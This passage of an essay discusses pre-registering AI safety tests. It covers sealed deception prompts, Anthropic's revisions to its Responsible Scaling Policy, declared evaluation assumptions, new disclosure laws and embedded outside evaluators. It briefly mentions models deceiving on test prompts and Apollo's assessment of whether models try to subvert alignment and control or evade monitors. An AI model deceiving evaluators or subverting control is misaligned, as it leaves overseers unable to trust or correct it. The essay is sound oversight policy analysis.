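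The researcher can reduce the risk by publishing the forecast, the scoring rule and the grader's instructions, and sealing only the prompts. Or she can register a program that generates prompts from a random number, and take that number from a public lottery drawn on the day of the release. Nobody, including her, would know the prompts before then.

She could also publish half of her prompts and seal the rest. If the next model deceives 10 times on the 500 public prompts and 30 times on the 500 sealed ones, it has probably seen the public half. She must split the prompts at random, or the sealed ones might be more likely to elicit deception in the first place.

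### Safety frameworks as promises made in advance

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they would consider dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires them. A framework resembles a registration because the company sets its thresholds and responses before the model exists. But it deals more with what the company will do than with what it expects to find, and the company can rewrite it.

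Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a given level of ability, for example in helping someone make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic left the requirements for much more capable models largely undefined.

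Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024. Its page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced the policy's tasks for measuring a model's autonomy with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

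Anthropic then extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six and stopped specifying tests in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), predefined tests might miss new dangers, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anyone who registers safety tests will face the same difficulty. But Anthropic could have kept the old tests, added the new ones and reported both, as careful researchers do when they depart from their plans.

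The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 without the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had been slow to act on safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

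Anthropic now publishes non-binding safety goals, which it grades openly, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It has moved its more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times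 that the policy did bind the company this way. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered the commitments broken, and that some no longer trusted any AI company's safety promises.

Unlike a researcher who switches outcomes, Anthropic announced the change and explained it. It also made the change before any model had reached the levels at which Anthropic expected to be unable to comply. But it already knew that its models were approaching some of the thresholds, and a registration is supposed to prevent changes made with that kind of knowledge. If Anthropic always meant the pause to depend on what competitors did, it could have written that condition into the 2023 rule, and fewer people would have relied on a promise it didn't intend to keep in all circumstances.

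The current version does include such conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise for when all its competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic itself decides whether these conditions hold, and it admits it will often lack the information to know.

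Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July 2026, and two of the revisions changed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. In July it added that the second test would not be met if progress stayed level only because help from AI was offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. The clarification is sensible, but a forecast made in May of when Anthropic would cross the threshold is now about a slightly different event.

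METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies with less advanced models, includes some useful restraints. The company forecasts when its models will reach each threshold and shares its estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. A committee approves any change to the policy at least two weeks before it takes effect, and an outside organisation checks compliance every year. A company could go further by applying a new threshold only to models it hasn't begun to train, which would let it correct its mistakes without changing the rule for a model whose abilities it could already see.

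### Stating the assumptions behind a test

A developer can meet every threshold in its framework and still be wrong about safety if its tests measure the wrong thing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. They list three assumptions for existing models:

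- The testers have thought of every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

They list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models. One is that a model must acquire certain simpler abilities before the dangerous one. Another is that the gap between them is large enough for testers to notice the simpler abilities and stop before the dangerous one appears. Apollo's disappointing results with precursor tests show why a company should justify such assumptions.

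Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development if a company fails to justify its assumptions. They believe that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, especially for AI systems that act on their own. A regulator who adopted the whole proposal today would therefore probably have to stop the most advanced projects immediately. People alarmed about AI risk may welcome that. An optimist can reply that no engineer can prove she has thought of every failure, and that other industries don't have to meet this standard.

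The two sides could agree on the declaration even if they disagree about the halt. The chatbot researcher might register the assumption that her grader catches at least 90 percent of deceptive answers, along with her plan to test it by having two people read 300 answers. If the grader catches only 60 percent, everyone can see which part of her argument has failed. A developer that listed its assumptions this way would give critics specific claims to check, even if no regulator acted on the results.

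### What the law requires companies to state in advance

As Anthropic notes, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Under California's law, SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. This requirement resembles the CONSORT rule for changed outcomes in medical trials.

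The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a forecast. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Signing is voluntary, though it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Companies send the full framework to the EU's AI Office but only have to publish a summary, and only if this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Officials may therefore be able to score a company's forecasts even if the public can't.

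These duties concern a company's general plans. They don't require it to state, before testing a particular model, what result it expects or how it will analyse the data.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators into their offices, having promised access similar to an employee's. The evaluators have published more about their plans than the companies usually publish about their own tests, but none of the plans described here is a full registration.

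In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that they will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
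- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Outsiders will be able to see whether Apollo's two promised reports address all four claims, but they can't tell what would make a claim false. For example, if the team found one ambiguous attempt in a million sessions, Apollo and OpenAI might describe it differently. Before looking at the records, Apollo could fix this by publishing its definition of an attempt and the number of sessions it will search.

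Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, planned to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. Its announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, set out the terms before the work began. Transluce would report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers would know about gaps in the evidence. However, the agreement forbade it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it would have access to at least one of these. OpenAI could also ask it to remove confidential information. The announcement contains no numerical predictions or analysis plan.

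Anthropic gives some outside evaluators more freedom to publish than others. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators with the lowest level of access need Anthropic's approval to publish at all. A public registration would be especially useful for them, because readers who knew a study had begun could ask why no result had appeared.

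Critics worry that the evaluators will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A registered plan would not have to narrow an evaluator's work further, because she could still explore anything odd she noticed, unless the scope set by the company prevented it.

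### Who pays, and whether registration delays a release

Writing a plan takes a researcher's time, and the benefit goes mostly to her readers. Reviewing other people's plans is also work, and it is usually unpaid. Public funders could pay for both, for instance by funding the write-up of null results, as Scher suggested.

Evaluating a company from the inside costs far more, and whoever pays may gain influence over the evaluation. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, a consulting firm it already does business with, and has discussed pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves. A nonprofit that uses its own money is more independent but may be able to afford fewer tests.

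For most tests, a developer can register its plan without delaying a release and losing ground to competitors, because staff can write the plan while the model is still in training. The company can also release the model before the forecast is scored, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4.

The objection is stronger against slow studies. Righetti, in his post for METR, wrote that in-depth studies "often don't fit into commercial release cycles". A laboratory trial of beginners takes months whether or not anyone registers it, so requiring one before a model's release would cause a real delay. Whether that requirement is justified depends on how dangerous the model might be.

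Outside review of the plan could also add some delay. A regulator could limit this by giving reviewers ten working days and letting the company proceed if they miss the deadline. If a company found an urgent fault the night before a release, its staff could still write down their planned test and the result they expected, and post a hash of the note before running the test.
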